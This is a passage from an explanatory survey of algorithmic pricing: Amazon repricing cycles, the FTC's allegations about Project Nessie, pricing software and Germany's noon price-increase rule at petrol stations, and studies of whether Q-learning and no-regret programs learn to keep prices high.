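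A small market from Musolff's simulations shows why a seller would use a repricing program. Two sellers have no costs and take turns setting a price in whole dollars. The cheaper one serves all the buyers, who purchase 20 − p units at a price of p. A monopolist would charge $10 and earn $100 per turn. One seller, the undercutter, always prices $1 below the other. The other, the resetter, also undercuts by $1, but when that would bring its price down to $4, it raises its price to $16 instead.

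After a jump to $16, the undercutter charges $15, the resetter $14, and so on until the undercutter reaches $5 and the resetter jumps again. On the way down, the lowest price averages $10, the monopoly price. Over the whole cycle, the undercutter earns about $50 a turn and the resetter about $38. The resetter earns less because it sells nothing while it leads the price back up. But two undercutters would drive the price down to cost and earn nothing. Each seller would therefore prefer to undercut a rival that resets, much as each side in the division of 100 wanted to be the one that had committed. Musolff proves that two resetters also end up pricing at cost if the price steps are small enough, since either could gain by holding its price just below the bottom of the other's cycle.

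The undercutter's floor affects what the resetter does, even though the undercutter's price never reaches it. If the floor were $4, the resetter could stop cycling, stay at $3 and sell to everybody, earning $51 a turn. With a floor of $3, the resetter would have to go down to $2 to do this and would earn only $36, less than it gets from cycling. The low floor is therefore a conditional commitment that doesn't show up in the price record, and it helps keep the average price high by making it more profitable for the rival to cycle than to stay below the floor.

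#### Why the cycles suggest commitment

Economists had a theory of such cycles, called Edgeworth cycles, long before repricers existed. In Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's 1988 model, sellers make a new decision at every turn. They undercut each other until one drops its price to cost. Both then wait, because each would rather the other raised its price first, until one of them raises its price at a random moment.

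In Musolff's alternative to the older theory, which he calls an equilibrium in delegated strategies, sellers choose only a type of rule and its floor and ceiling, and software sets the prices. In this model, the price stops falling before it reaches cost, and the same seller is always the first to raise it, without waiting. Repricing menus also have no setting for dropping straight to cost and waiting a random time, which the older theory requires. Musolff reports that the delegated model fits the data better.

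This is the best evidence in the study that the rules bind. A seller who reconsidered at every turn would sometimes keep its price at the bottom, hoping the rival would raise its price first, but a seller whose program resets on schedule has given up that option until somebody edits the settings. The inference is indirect, because it rests on which of two models fits better, and it applies only to the hours or days between edits. It doesn't show that a seller would keep a rule that had started to lose money.

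The model also works only if shoppers are very sensitive to price. In one version with less sensitive buyers, the cycle survives only if each undercut takes at least about 5% of the other seller's demand. Amazon easily meets this condition, since Musolff estimates that a seller loses more than half of its demand through the Buy Box when a rival cuts its price by just 1%. The number of sellers is a bigger obstacle. If two or more programs undercut whatever price is lowest, they respond to each other and not to the seller who has raised its price to the ceiling, so no cycle can start.

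Cycling is rare, even among products chosen because at least one seller used a repricer. Musolff's detection program found exactly one cycling offer on a product 1.49% of the time. When it found at least one, it found two 35.31% of the time, which is far more than chance would produce and suggests that many of the cycles are real. The program misses some cycles because it is deliberately strict, counting a cycle only if the price falls in at least seven steps and the cycle belongs to a run of four or more.

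Cycling could become more common if sellers keep choosing among today's rules. In Musolff's long-run model, sellers meet at random, and only pairs of an undercutter and a resetter reach the monopoly price on average. Such pairs can make up at most half of all pairs, so the average price across markets could rise at most halfway from cost to the monopoly price. That would be a large increase from a market of undercutters, but it is a projection.

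### Selling against a repricer

*Essays in Applied Microeconomics* (Bramante, 2024) reports a field experiment, run with three co-authors, that tested a repricer by competing with it. The team opened two seller accounts on an online marketplace, stocked both with the same cheap product and let different programs set the prices, always between 2.00 and 2.65. The marketplace almost always featured the cheaper seller. Each contest lasted about a day and a half, and the team measured how much of that time each account was featured.

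Prices on this marketplace stayed fixed for five or ten minutes after each change, and both sellers' new prices usually appeared at the same time. This makes a plain undercutting program easy to beat. If it always goes two cents below the lowest price, a rival can predict its next price and go one cent below that. The team wrote a program that did this down to the floor and then reset to the ceiling. It should have been featured about 95% of the time but was featured 86.5% of the time, because the marketplace didn't always update the two prices together.

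The team then replaced it with a commercial repricer advertised as using artificial intelligence and set to maximize profit. Against the plain undercutter, the commercial program was featured less than half of the time throughout. It sometimes held or raised its price, and a full cycle took about 500 minutes instead of roughly 125. The undercutter kept undercutting, and the commercial program gained nothing by holding or raising its price, though someone who saw only its prices might have taken this for a firm stand against a price war.

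The team's own learning program did better. It used EXP3, a method that chooses among a few actions and gradually favors those that have worked well. Here the actions were to match the current lowest price or to go two or four cents below or above it. Against the undercutter, the program soon settled on undercutting by four cents, and it was featured more than half the time and increasingly often. It also beat the commercial program in direct competition.

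This is one vendor's product, and Bramante acknowledges that it may have needed longer to learn, or may have been trying to exhaust the rival's stock and then sell alone at a high price. Time as the featured seller is also not the same as profit. The experiment is more informative about the undercutting rule. The researchers held that rule fixed and made it respond to every price, so it meets the first two tests by design. It also meets the third, because the learning program discovered how to respond to it within a day and a half without being shown the code. But in this case, being predictable hurt the committed seller.

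In Musolff's small market, the undercutter earned more than its rival. Timing explains the difference from Bramante's marketplace. Musolff's sellers took turns changing prices, so the undercutter always saw the price it had to beat. On Bramante's marketplace, both prices changed at once, so the undercutter was always responding to a price that was about to change. An undercutting rule can therefore be a strong or weak position depending on how a website schedules its updates. The undercutter's best defense would have been to stay at its floor instead of following the price back up. Commercial repricers often allow this, but a seller would have to see the need for it.

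### Amazon's own systems

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, alleges that Amazon used rivals' predictability on a much larger scale. The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's note *The FTC and State Case Against Amazon Highlights Risks and Impacts* (2024) identifies three algorithms in the complaint, all of which rely on Amazon's monitoring of prices across the internet.

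The best-known repricing program is Amazon's Project Nessie. According to Insurance Journal's (2023) account of the FTC's complaint, Amazon began testing it in 2010 to see whether other online retailers tracked its prices. The program allegedly picked out products on which Amazon predicted other stores would match a price increase. Amazon raised those prices and kept them high when other sites followed. The FTC puts the excess profit at more than $1 billion. According to Fortune (2023), the FTC also alleges that Amazon deployed the system in 2014, switched it on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, and in 2018 used it to price items that shoppers viewed more than 400 million times.

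If these allegations are right, Nessie itself was hardly a commitment. Amazon could switch it off, did so repeatedly, and chose products on which it expected rivals to follow its price. But Amazon could count on its rivals' pricing rules. A retailer whose program matches Amazon's price has made a conditional commitment, perhaps without thinking of it as one, and anyone who discovers the rule can lead that retailer's price up. A competitor that resets its price leads Musolff's undercutters up in the same way.

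Amazon replied that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" an old tool that ran for a few years on a subset of products. A spokesperson said the tool was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. Former employees described a similar problem, according to GeekWire. When Target held a sale, Amazon and other retailers matched the lower price, and they stayed there after the sale ended because they were still matching each other. Matching rules can keep prices low as firmly as they can keep them high, and low prices recover only if one seller raises its price first. Amazon's explanation is therefore plausible, but a program that can raise prices stuck at an unsustainable level can also raise prices that were already sustainable. The program allegedly selected products based on whether rivals would follow its price increases, which is consistent with both purposes.

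The second system matched other retailers' discounts. According to the complaint, as quoted by GeekWire, the goal was to ensure that a rival that cut its prices got lower margins and no extra scale, so that rivals would stop trying to compete on price. The complaint also says Amazon predicted that "prices will go up" as a result. This system is much closer to a true commitment than Nessie, since its response was automatic and rivals could learn about it from their own disappointing sales. Amazon answers that matching low prices gives shoppers low prices, and that the FTC "has it backwards". Shoppers do pay less when Amazon matches a discount, but the dispute is over whether the system deterred rivals from offering other discounts, which wouldn't appear in a price record.

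The third targets sellers on Amazon's own marketplace. The FTC says that since 2015 Amazon has disqualified a seller's offer from the Buy Box when it finds a lower price on another website (Rhodes 2026, *Price Fixing*). A seller can foresee this penalty before setting a price elsewhere and can avoid it by charging more there. The FTC and the states claim that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year, while Amazon says the rules are about customer trust.

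The court hasn't yet decided whether any of this broke federal law. In autumn 2024 Judge John Chun let the FTC's case proceed and dismissed some of the states' claims, Fortune (2024) reported. In March 2025 he permanently dismissed New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's claims over the price-raising project because he found nothing "unconscionable" about matching rivals' price increases, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*. That ruling concerned state law and did not end the federal case. Amazon and the FTC filed their final pretrial answers on November 25, 2026, and replies are due on December 23. Judge Chun is to hear the case without a jury from March 29, 2027, although the two sides have argued in court filings over whether to keep that date.

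## What happens at petrol stations when software, or a law, changes how prices can move?

Petrol stations are easier to study than Amazon, where much of the dispute is about things outsiders can't see, such as its costs and its reasons for matching a price. Standard petrol is nearly the same product everywhere, every station posts its price, and wholesale prices are public, so researchers can estimate a station's margin, the part of the price left after taxes and the cost of the fuel. Germany also has an almost complete record of prices. Since August 2013, its stations, now about 15,000, have had to report every price change in real time to a unit of the federal cartel office, which shares the data with price-comparison apps. Some postcodes have only one or two stations, so researchers can compare stations with and without a local rival.

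### Finding the stations that use software

The German data record prices but not which stations used pricing software. According to trade publications, algorithmic pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for signs of its use in prices from January 2016 to December 2018. They measured how many times a day each station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly the station responded to a rival's change. For each measure, they tested every week in a long window as a possible turning point and chose the one when the station's behavior changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its three turning points fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the turning points came in mid-2017.

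Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a manager who buys new software may also be more skilled or may be responding to a change in the local market. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrument, which is something that affects whether a station adopts but shouldn't otherwise affect its margin. A brand's head office can encourage adoption by subsidizing the software and training staff, and it is unlikely to do this because of conditions at one station. The estimates rely only on the part of adoption that this share predicts.

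| Stations compared | Change in margin, cents per litre |
|---|---|
| All adopters | +0.8 (about 9%) |
| Adopters with no rival in their postcode | no significant change |
| Adopters with a rival in their postcode | +0.9 |
| Two-station markets where one adopts | no change |
| Two-station markets where both adopt | +3.2 (about 38%) |

In the version published three years later, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted the pricing software.

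The instrument would fail if a brand told its stations to aim for higher margins when it introduced the software. Such an order should also have raised margins at stations without a local rival, and those margins didn't rise. This is only a partial check, because those stations may already have been charging as much as they profitably could.

### Why one adopter isn't enough

In Brown and MacKay's model, a single fast and committed firm can raise both firms' prices. The closest German equivalent is a two-station market where only one station has adopted pricing software, and margins there didn't change. This result fits mutual coordination better than coercion.

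The worked example from that model suggests why both stations might need the software. If both firms charge 1.50, each earns 0.94. A firm that cuts its price to 1.40 earns 0.98 until the other matches the cut, and 0.91 after that. If one station has software that matches cuts immediately and the other relies on a person who reacts more slowly, the slower station has no reason to cut. The faster one still does, because it can profit until its rival notices. It would have to commit to not undercutting, and the German results give no sign that single adopters did this. If both stations have the software, neither can profit from a cut, so neither needs to make that commitment.

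Assad and colleagues' data on price changes support this explanation. Where both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. These changes came at about the same time as margins rose.

Margins didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations adopted the software. Assad and colleagues read the delay as a sign that the programs were learning not to compete, since learning programs in simulations also take a long time to settle. Managers who gradually changed the programs' settings after watching their rivals could have produced the same delay. Most adoption took place in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so they cover only about half a year of higher margins in many of these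 markets.

The evidence passes two of the three tests for commitment. The adopters' prices reacted to rivals, and the rivals changed their behavior. We don't know whether the stations were bound to their rules, because price data don't show how often anyone edited the software. The results also don't rule out coercion elsewhere. A station without the software could still look up its rivals' prices on an app, so a single adopter may have had too small a speed advantage to coerce anyone.

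### Sweden, where the software is known

*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses Swedish data from 2021 to 2023 that identify the algorithm in use at each station at each time, so adoption didn't have to be inferred. Only a handful of stations used artificial intelligence. They changed prices much more often after adopting it, which supports one of the signs of adoption that Assad and colleagues looked for. But their margins were on average somewhat lower than before. The stations charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand, so the software seems to have adjusted prices to the time of day more than it kept them high.

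The two countries' results are compatible. Sweden had so few AI stations that most of them probably faced rivals that didn't use AI, and German stations that adopted it alone didn't raise their margins either. The Swedish stations are also too few to show what would happen if the software became common.

Simple pricing rules were much more widespread than learning programs. Three of Sweden's four major chains used rule-based algorithms from outside suppliers. Friberg's results suggest that, among stations with only one competitor within a ten-minute drive, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did. A simple matching rule could therefore discourage undercutting as effectively as a learning program does.

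### A commitment imposed by law

Since April 1, 2026, the fuel price law in the Bundestag's *Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpaket* has allowed petrol stations across Germany to raise their prices only once a day, at noon. They may cut prices at any time. Stations that break the rule can be fined up to €100,000, according to tuenews (2026).

Each noon price is therefore a commitment not to charge more for the next 24 hours. In the first month, under 3% of price changes broke the rule, according to the Bundesregierung's *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (2026), the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question. More than 90% of the violations fell between 11:30 and 12:30, which suggests that some were technical problems. Stations had changed their prices 20–22 times a day on average, and this fell to 6 or 7.

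The German law restricts stations in the opposite direction from the promise not to undercut in Brown and MacKay's model. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026) cites a study of Italian petrol stations by Andreoli-Versbach and Franck, who found that infrequent, large price changes can work as a commitment and help firms coordinate. A station that rarely changes its price is unlikely to undercut its rivals the next day. The German law leaves stations free to undercut and only stops them from raising prices again, so it might seem more likely to lower prices.

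#### Why a station might cut less

Denter explains why the rule could have the opposite effect. A station that sets its price too high at noon can lower it an hour later, but one that sets it too low has to wait until the next day to raise it.

An example based on Denter's model shows the trade-off. A station with no costs and no competitors sells 2 − p units at a price of p when demand is low and 4 − p when it is high. Its most profitable price is 1.00 when demand is low and 2.00 when it is high. Demand is low just after noon and has an even chance of being high later. If the station charges 1.00 now, it can't charge more later, and it expects to earn 3.00 over the two periods. If it charges 1.33 now, it earns 0.11 less in the first period but 0.56 more in the second if demand is high. Its expected profit rises to 3.17, the most it can earn under the rule.

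The average price, however, is 1.25 with or without the rule, because the station charges more when demand is low but can't go above 1.33 when demand is high. Denter proves that the average rises only if the station charges its high-demand price from the start, which it does when high demand is likely enough and sufficiently stronger than low demand. In the model, the station then sells nothing while demand is low. Denter suggests that this case could explain the higher prices seen in Germany, but real stations kept selling fuel all day. The model plausibly explains why stations would cut prices less after noon, but it doesn't easily explain a higher average price.

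Competition, which Denter leaves out, could add to the effect. In the earlier example, both firms charge 1.50. If the profits are hourly and the rival takes an hour to match a cut to 1.40, the firm that cuts gains 0.04 in the first hour and then loses 0.03 an hour until prices go back up. If they go back up two hours after the cut, the cut is profitable. If the firm cuts at 1 p.m. under the noon rule, the losses last 22 hours and are much larger than the gain. Software that matches cuts faster would reduce the gain.

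The law also gives every station the same time to raise its price, so none has to go first. Before April, German prices rose and fell seven or eight times a day, and a station that raised its price first could lose customers, like a seller on Amazon that resets its price. Franck (2026), a co-author of the Italian study, warned a parliamentary committee about the fixed time in *Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung*, twelve days before the law took effect. He expected it to make tacit collusion easier and expected stations to add a "safety surcharge" at noon. He proposed allowing changes several times a day, for instance every two hours, and restricting increases and cuts equally.

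#### What happened to margins

*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) was the first evaluation, and it came within weeks. It compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the 14 days before and after April 1, using wholesale prices in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp trading region as the cost of the fuel. It tested whether margins jumped from their earlier trend when the law took effect, allowing for weekdays and holidays.

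Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. The increase reached about 8 cents in the first week and then settled slightly below 6. For diesel, the estimate with all controls was 2.3 cents, with a standard error of 2.5, so the true effect could plausibly have been zero or as large as the effect on petrol.

Prices also followed a new daily pattern. The motoring association ADAC studied more than 14,000 stations in the first two and a half weeks of April and found that petrol jumped by about 9 cents at noon and diesel by 10.5 cents, according to heise's *ADAC*. Prices then fell slowly to 2.7 cents below the daily average just before the next noon. ADAC described the noon increase as a risk surcharge, much as Franck had predicted. But a coordinated increase would also appear as a jump at noon, so the daily pattern can't distinguish between the two.

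Small and independent brands raised their margins the most. Brands with 400 or more stations raised theirs by about 0.8 cents less. Jung and colleagues suggest that large companies held back because they were more worried about regulators. The difference is small, but it does not support the idea that the big chains drove the increase.

The study's main weakness is that the law applied to every German station on the same day, leaving none to compare with. Jung and colleagues had to assume that margins would otherwise have continued on their earlier path, but other events could have changed them that month. The Iran war had begun on February 28, and the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz had raised pump prices by 30 to 50 cents a litre within a few weeks, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). Easter also fell in the first week of the new rule. In ZEW's *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation*, a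 summary from the research institute that published the study, Schildknecht notes that petrol prices had adjusted to the war more slowly than diesel prices. Some of the April increase in petrol margins could therefore have been a delayed adjustment to the war. That is less likely to be the whole explanation, because margins jumped on the day of the reform after two fairly steady weeks.

A later evaluation, *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy*, reached a similar result by using a statistical model to estimate what prices would have been without the rule. It put the effect on petrol at nearly 5 cents and found no discernible effect on diesel. The agreement is reassuring, but the same oil shock complicates both estimates. A temporary fuel tax cut of about 17 cents a litre began on May 1, which makes it harder to isolate the rule's effect after April.

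The German government's figures raise a different doubt, about how much of the extra 5 to 6 cents came from the stations' own pricing. The gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on April 1 and peaked again on April 8, but then fell back to roughly its late-March level. For petrol, the gap between wholesale and crude oil prices rose in early April and stayed up. Jung and colleagues compared pump prices with prices at the Dutch and Belgian ports. If the government used German wholesale prices instead, both accounts could be right, and refineries and wholesalers might have kept part of the extra 5 to 6 cents. The government cautioned that the market was too volatile for firm conclusions about the gap between crude oil and pump prices.

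#### Does Austria's experience help?

Germany took the idea from Austria, which has limited stations to one increase a day since 2009, according to tuenews. Jung and colleagues compare the German law with Austria's 2011 regulation. Denter cites an estimate by Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert that Austrian prices fell, especially for petrol, but the same kind of rule tended to raise prices and profits in Haucap and Müller's laboratory markets.

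Austria's price-comparison apps show only the cheaper half of the stations in an area, so a station that cuts its price may become visible to more drivers. This gives stations a reason to cut even though they can't raise the price again until the next day. Germany left this feature out, and its apps show every station. If Austria's rule did lower prices there, it might therefore not do the same in Germany.

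The choice of noon may matter too. Siemroth (2026), in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, modelled the German proposal before it became law and found that a reset at 11:00 would produce the lowest traffic-weighted average price, with stations charging the same price all day. Under the actual noon reset, prices have instead jumped at noon and fallen until the next morning.

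#### The rule's future

By summer, the rule had made prices change less often but by larger amounts. *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), a July report from the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's cartel office, attributes far fewer price fluctuations to the rule. In June, ADAC reported record price swings within the day, according to DPA's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules* (2026). Drivers can now predict when petrol will be cheapest, but those who have to fill up in the early afternoon pay more.

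The German motoring club ADAC called for an end to the rule in September as the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, considered abolishing it, according to RTL's *Spritpreise* (2026). About two thirds of independent stations also wanted to abolish it completely, according to a survey reported in dpa-AFX's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026). This is surprising, because small and independent brands had the largest increases in margins in April. Their higher margins may not have lasted, they may have lost sales, or they may have wanted to be able to correct a price that was too low.

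The Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026) reported on December 4 that most participants at a meeting held by the economics ministry also favored abolishing the 12 o'clock rule. The law requires an official evaluation after one year, which would cover a much longer period than the first two weeks of April.

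## Do learning algorithms coordinate on high prices without being told to?

Assad and colleagues suspected that the German petrol stations' programs had learned not to compete, but they couldn't inspect the software to check. Simulations avoid this problem because researchers write the programs and can see what each one would do in any situation. Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning.

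### How Q-learning sets a price

Q-learning is easy to illustrate in Normann and colleagues' market, where two firms choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. A Q-learning program for this market keeps a table with 36 rows and 6 columns. Each row is a state, which is a pair of prices the firms might have charged in the last round. Each column is an action, which is a price the program could charge now. Each entry estimates the total profit from charging that price in that state and pricing as well as possible afterwards, with each round's profit counting 5% less than the previous round's.

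In every round, the program finds the row for the last round's prices and usually charges the price with the highest entry. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead. This is called exploration, and without it the program might never discover a better price. Exploration is constant at first and fades over time. After each round, the program updates a single entry, using a learning rate r between 0 and 1:

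new entry = (1 − r) × old entry + r × (profit this round + 0.95 × best entry in the new row)

Suppose the rival follows the rule from Normann and colleagues' experiment, which punishes a cut for one round. Charging 4 forever is worth 120 ÷ 0.05, or 2,400, while cutting once to 3 and taking the punishment is worth 2,374.5. If the table's entry for the cut is wrongly set at 2,500 and r is 0.1, trying the cut once lowers the entry only to about 2,487. Even if every other entry is correct, the program must make this cut 16 times before its entry falls below the one for charging 4. Learning takes longer if the rival is also experimenting, because the same cut then has different consequences each time.

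### High prices and a forced price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the simulations that most later studies respond to. Two firms sold similar products, and a learning program for each firm chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price of 1.47 to just above the joint-monopoly price of 1.93. The programs started with no knowledge of the market, couldn't communicate, and had no instructions to cooperate. For each combination of learning rate and exploration, the researchers ran 1,000 markets, each until the programs' strategies had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

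The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, it was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had not learned to undercut each other. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program also cut its price in response, and prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven rounds. In markets that had settled at 1.78, the second program dropped its price by about 13%, whatever the size of the forced cut. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3–4% on average. Across all markets, more than 95% of the cuts that would have earned the most in the short run were unprofitable overall.

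The programs also priced close to competitively when punishment was impossible or pointless. When they had no memory of past prices, their profits were only slightly higher than the coarse price grid would explain. The index fell to 0.16 when each round counted only 35% as much as the one before.

The programs' strategies react to the rival, but a program that is still learning is not bound to its strategy. Each trained program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival, and when Calvano and colleagues paired the programs with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered most of the way as the programs revised their strategies, which took less than a tenth of the original learning time.

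In Timo Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), Q-learning programs take turns setting prices instead, so each must hold its price while the other responds. They can learn to collude when there are few possible prices, but with more prices they increasingly settle into uneven cycles that are still above the competitive level, somewhat like the cycles of undercutting and resetting on Amazon. Holding a price for a turn is a brief commitment, which may make coordination easier. Calvano and colleagues doubt that turn-taking is a suitable assumption for software that can change prices very quickly, and their own programs reached high prices without it.

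### Did the programs collude or fail to learn?

Critics accept that prices in these simulations are high but disagree about why. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suggested that the programs explore too little. A program that has rarely tried undercutting may have the wrong value for it in its table and so keep charging a high price. An outside observer could easily mistake this for a commitment to the high price. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* cites later work by Abada and co-authors in which collusion disappears when programs explore enough.

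Calvano and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since their index tended to be highest when exploration was extensive. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, help explain the conflict. They allowed only two prices, competitive and monopoly, so they could examine every possible strategy. About 1% of the pairs of programs ended up with strategies that reward high prices and punish cuts when exploration faded fastest, compared with 55% when it faded 10,000 times more slowly. But if exploration never fades and the programs choose at random more than about 29% of the time, the strategy that punishes a cut and then forgives it is no longer an equilibrium. Coordination therefore seems to need a lot of exploration that eventually stops.

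The critics are right about some of the high prices, though. In den Boer and colleagues' main simulation, about 53% of the pairs settled on strategies that weren't an equilibrium, so at least one program could have done better. About half of the markets in Calvano and colleagues' main setting weren't in equilibrium either, but the programs there missed only about 0.2% of their potential profit on average, which is too little to explain an index of 0.85.

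John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes attribute the high prices to the learning rule. An ordinary Q-learning program updates only the entry for the price it charged. They also tested programs that calculate what every other price would have earned and update all the entries at once. If both firms charge 4 in the small market, such a program immediately calculates that 3 would have earned 180 instead of 120. According to den Boer and colleagues, these programs ended up charging competitive prices.

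In a reply, *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano and his co-authors argue that the difference comes from how the slower programs explore. Asker and colleagues' programs explored mechanically, while those of Calvano and his co-authors explored at random. Exploration can be mechanical if every entry starts out too high, because each price then earns less than its entry predicts and the program moves on to the next. The reply maintains that programs exploring at random learn genuine collusion. That defends the original result, but it doesn't show that firms would choose a program that ignores what other prices would have earned.

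*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), by Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza, describes another way programs can arrive at high prices. Suppose two programs with no memory have both been charging a low price. Their estimates of what that price earns fall together until both rate a high price as more profitable, and they switch at about the same time. Both then earn more, which raises their estimates for the high price further. Their estimates are linked because they learn from the same market, and neither is punishing the other. This probably isn't what happened in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, where removing the programs' memory eliminated most of the extra profit, but it could happen with other learning rules.

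Den Boer and colleagues also object to the forced price cut, because strategies that aren't collusive can produce the same dip and recovery. The shape of the dip is weak evidence for that reason. It is harder to dismiss the findings that the cuts were unprofitable and that after a small forced cut both programs went on to charge even less. A program that was simply drifting back to its usual price would not lower its price further.

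The time the programs need to learn is a bigger problem. In the middle of Calvano and colleagues' range of settings, the programs took 850,000 rounds on average to settle. At 90 seconds a round, that is about 2.4 years. The programs discount each round by 5%, so a profit 100 rounds away counts for less than 1% of the same profit today. The gains from collusion come so late that they hardly count toward the objective the programs were maximizing. Calvano and colleagues respond that prices start rising long before the programs settle, and that firms could train the programs in a simulated market first. But training in advance helps less if a program has to learn again when it meets a new rival.

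The published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the firms in these simulations are committed to using the same algorithm with the same settings and starting it at the same time, even though the first alternative rule the researchers tried outperformed it. The paper suggests that firms might need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange this. The simulations also assume, without explaining why, that firms keep their learning programs. They show that algorithms can coordinate without instructions, but they are poor evidence of how often this would happen between firms that choose their software independently.

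### High prices without threats

High prices can also arise when neither firm punishes the other. This result involves *no-regret* learners, which researchers also study as bidders in advertising auctions. A program's regret is how much more it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, chosen with hindsight. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever its rival does. EXP3, the method that beat a commercial repricer in Bramante's field experiment, has this property.

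Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, studied a market in which one firm installs a no-regret learner and a second firm then chooses a pricing strategy. The second firm can draw its price at random each round from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the learner charges.

Suppose two firms with no costs set prices in cents, and one buyer a day will pay up to $10 and buys from the cheaper firm. Ordinary competition would drive the price down to a cent or two. Suppose instead that the first firm uses a learning algorithm to set its price, while the second charges $10 on a random 55% of days and $5 on the rest. The first firm would earn $4.99 a day by charging $4.99 and selling every day, but an average of $5.49 a day by charging $9.99 and selling on 55% of days, so its algorithm learns to charge $9.99. The second firm sells whenever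 it charges $5, earning an average of $2.25 a day, and the buyer pays an average of $7.74.

The second firm can earn more by spreading out its lower prices. Under its best fixed distribution, it charges $10 about 37% of the time and otherwise draws a price between $3.68 and $10, with lower prices more likely. Each firm then earns about $3.68 a day. A simpler strategy also raises prices. If the second firm picked any price between $0 and $10 with equal probability, the learner would settle at about $5, and the second firm would earn $1.25 a day. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices end up high whenever the second firm earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random.

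Neither firm can gain much by switching strategies. The second firm's distribution never changes, so the learner can't do better than the best single price, which it eventually finds. If the learner also meets the somewhat stricter standard of no swap regret, the second firm can't do noticeably better than its best fixed distribution, even by reacting to the learner.

The second firm's price changes from day to day, but its stance is fixed because the probabilities don't depend on the learner's price. The learner charges $9.99 because that price earns the most against this distribution, not because it fears punishment. On any single day, though, the second firm would earn more by charging $9.98. If it did this every day, the learner would stop making sales at $9.99 and lower its price. That prospect alone might keep a patient firm to its distribution, but an impatient one would need something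 to bind it. As in Brown and MacKay's model, the firm must resist undercutting a rival that charges a high price.

Harrington's test for collusion, which is based on rewards and punishments, would not flag this pair of strategies. If a regulator forced one firm to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, the other firm would not retaliate. The result is a mathematical proof and doesn't show that any firm prices this way.

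### Learning programs against people

People also coordinate on high prices, so it matters whether programs do it more. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, compared people and programs in the 60-buyer market, with either two or three firms. He trained Q-learning programs against each other, selected one that was profitable and hard to exploit, and turned off its learning before it faced people. Normann and colleagues later used this program in their delegation experiment. The program follows a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. After a price cut, it returned to a price of 4 only once every firm had charged 1.

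The table gives average market prices. The markets without people use programs with the same settings as the selected one.

| Firms using the program | Two-firm market | Three-firm market |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Three | – | 2.26 |

With two firms, a single program made no significant difference, but two programs charged almost the monopoly price. The German petrol stations showed a similar pattern. With three firms, people caught up with the programs as they gained experience. By their third game, people averaged 2.40, not significantly different from the programs' 2.26.

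A single program competing with two people in a three-firm market seems to have lowered prices, although the evidence is weak. After a price cut, the program returned to charging 4 only if both people charged 1 in the same round and then both charged 4, which most pairs failed to do. Normann and Sternberg found that a tit-for-tat program raised prices, so a fixed rule may raise prices only if people can easily work out together how to satisfy it.

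Werner also estimated that when one person faced one program, about 61% of people always charged 4, which earns 120 a round. Another 29% undercut the program at 3, charged 1 during the punishment and then undercut it again, even though this earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105. Against two programs, the same strategy averages 100 and always charging 4 earns 80, but still only about 29% of people undercut.

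The same behavior helps explain why prices fell in Normann and colleagues' experiment when participants could delegate to the program. In the first game, full delegation raised the average price from about 2.5 to 3.2. But in markets where only one participant delegated, that participant earned an average of only 57 a round, while the opponent earned 95. In about 35% of these markets, the opponent repeatedly undercut the program and waited out the punishment. The delegating participant then earned about 21 a round, compared with 90 in the other markets where only one participant delegated. Fewer participants delegated in later games, and prices fell.

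Normann and colleagues think the undercutters wanted to beat their opponents, since practice rounds and written instructions had shown them that cooperating paid more. The program's punishment made undercutting unprofitable, but that didn't deter players who cared more about winning than about profit.

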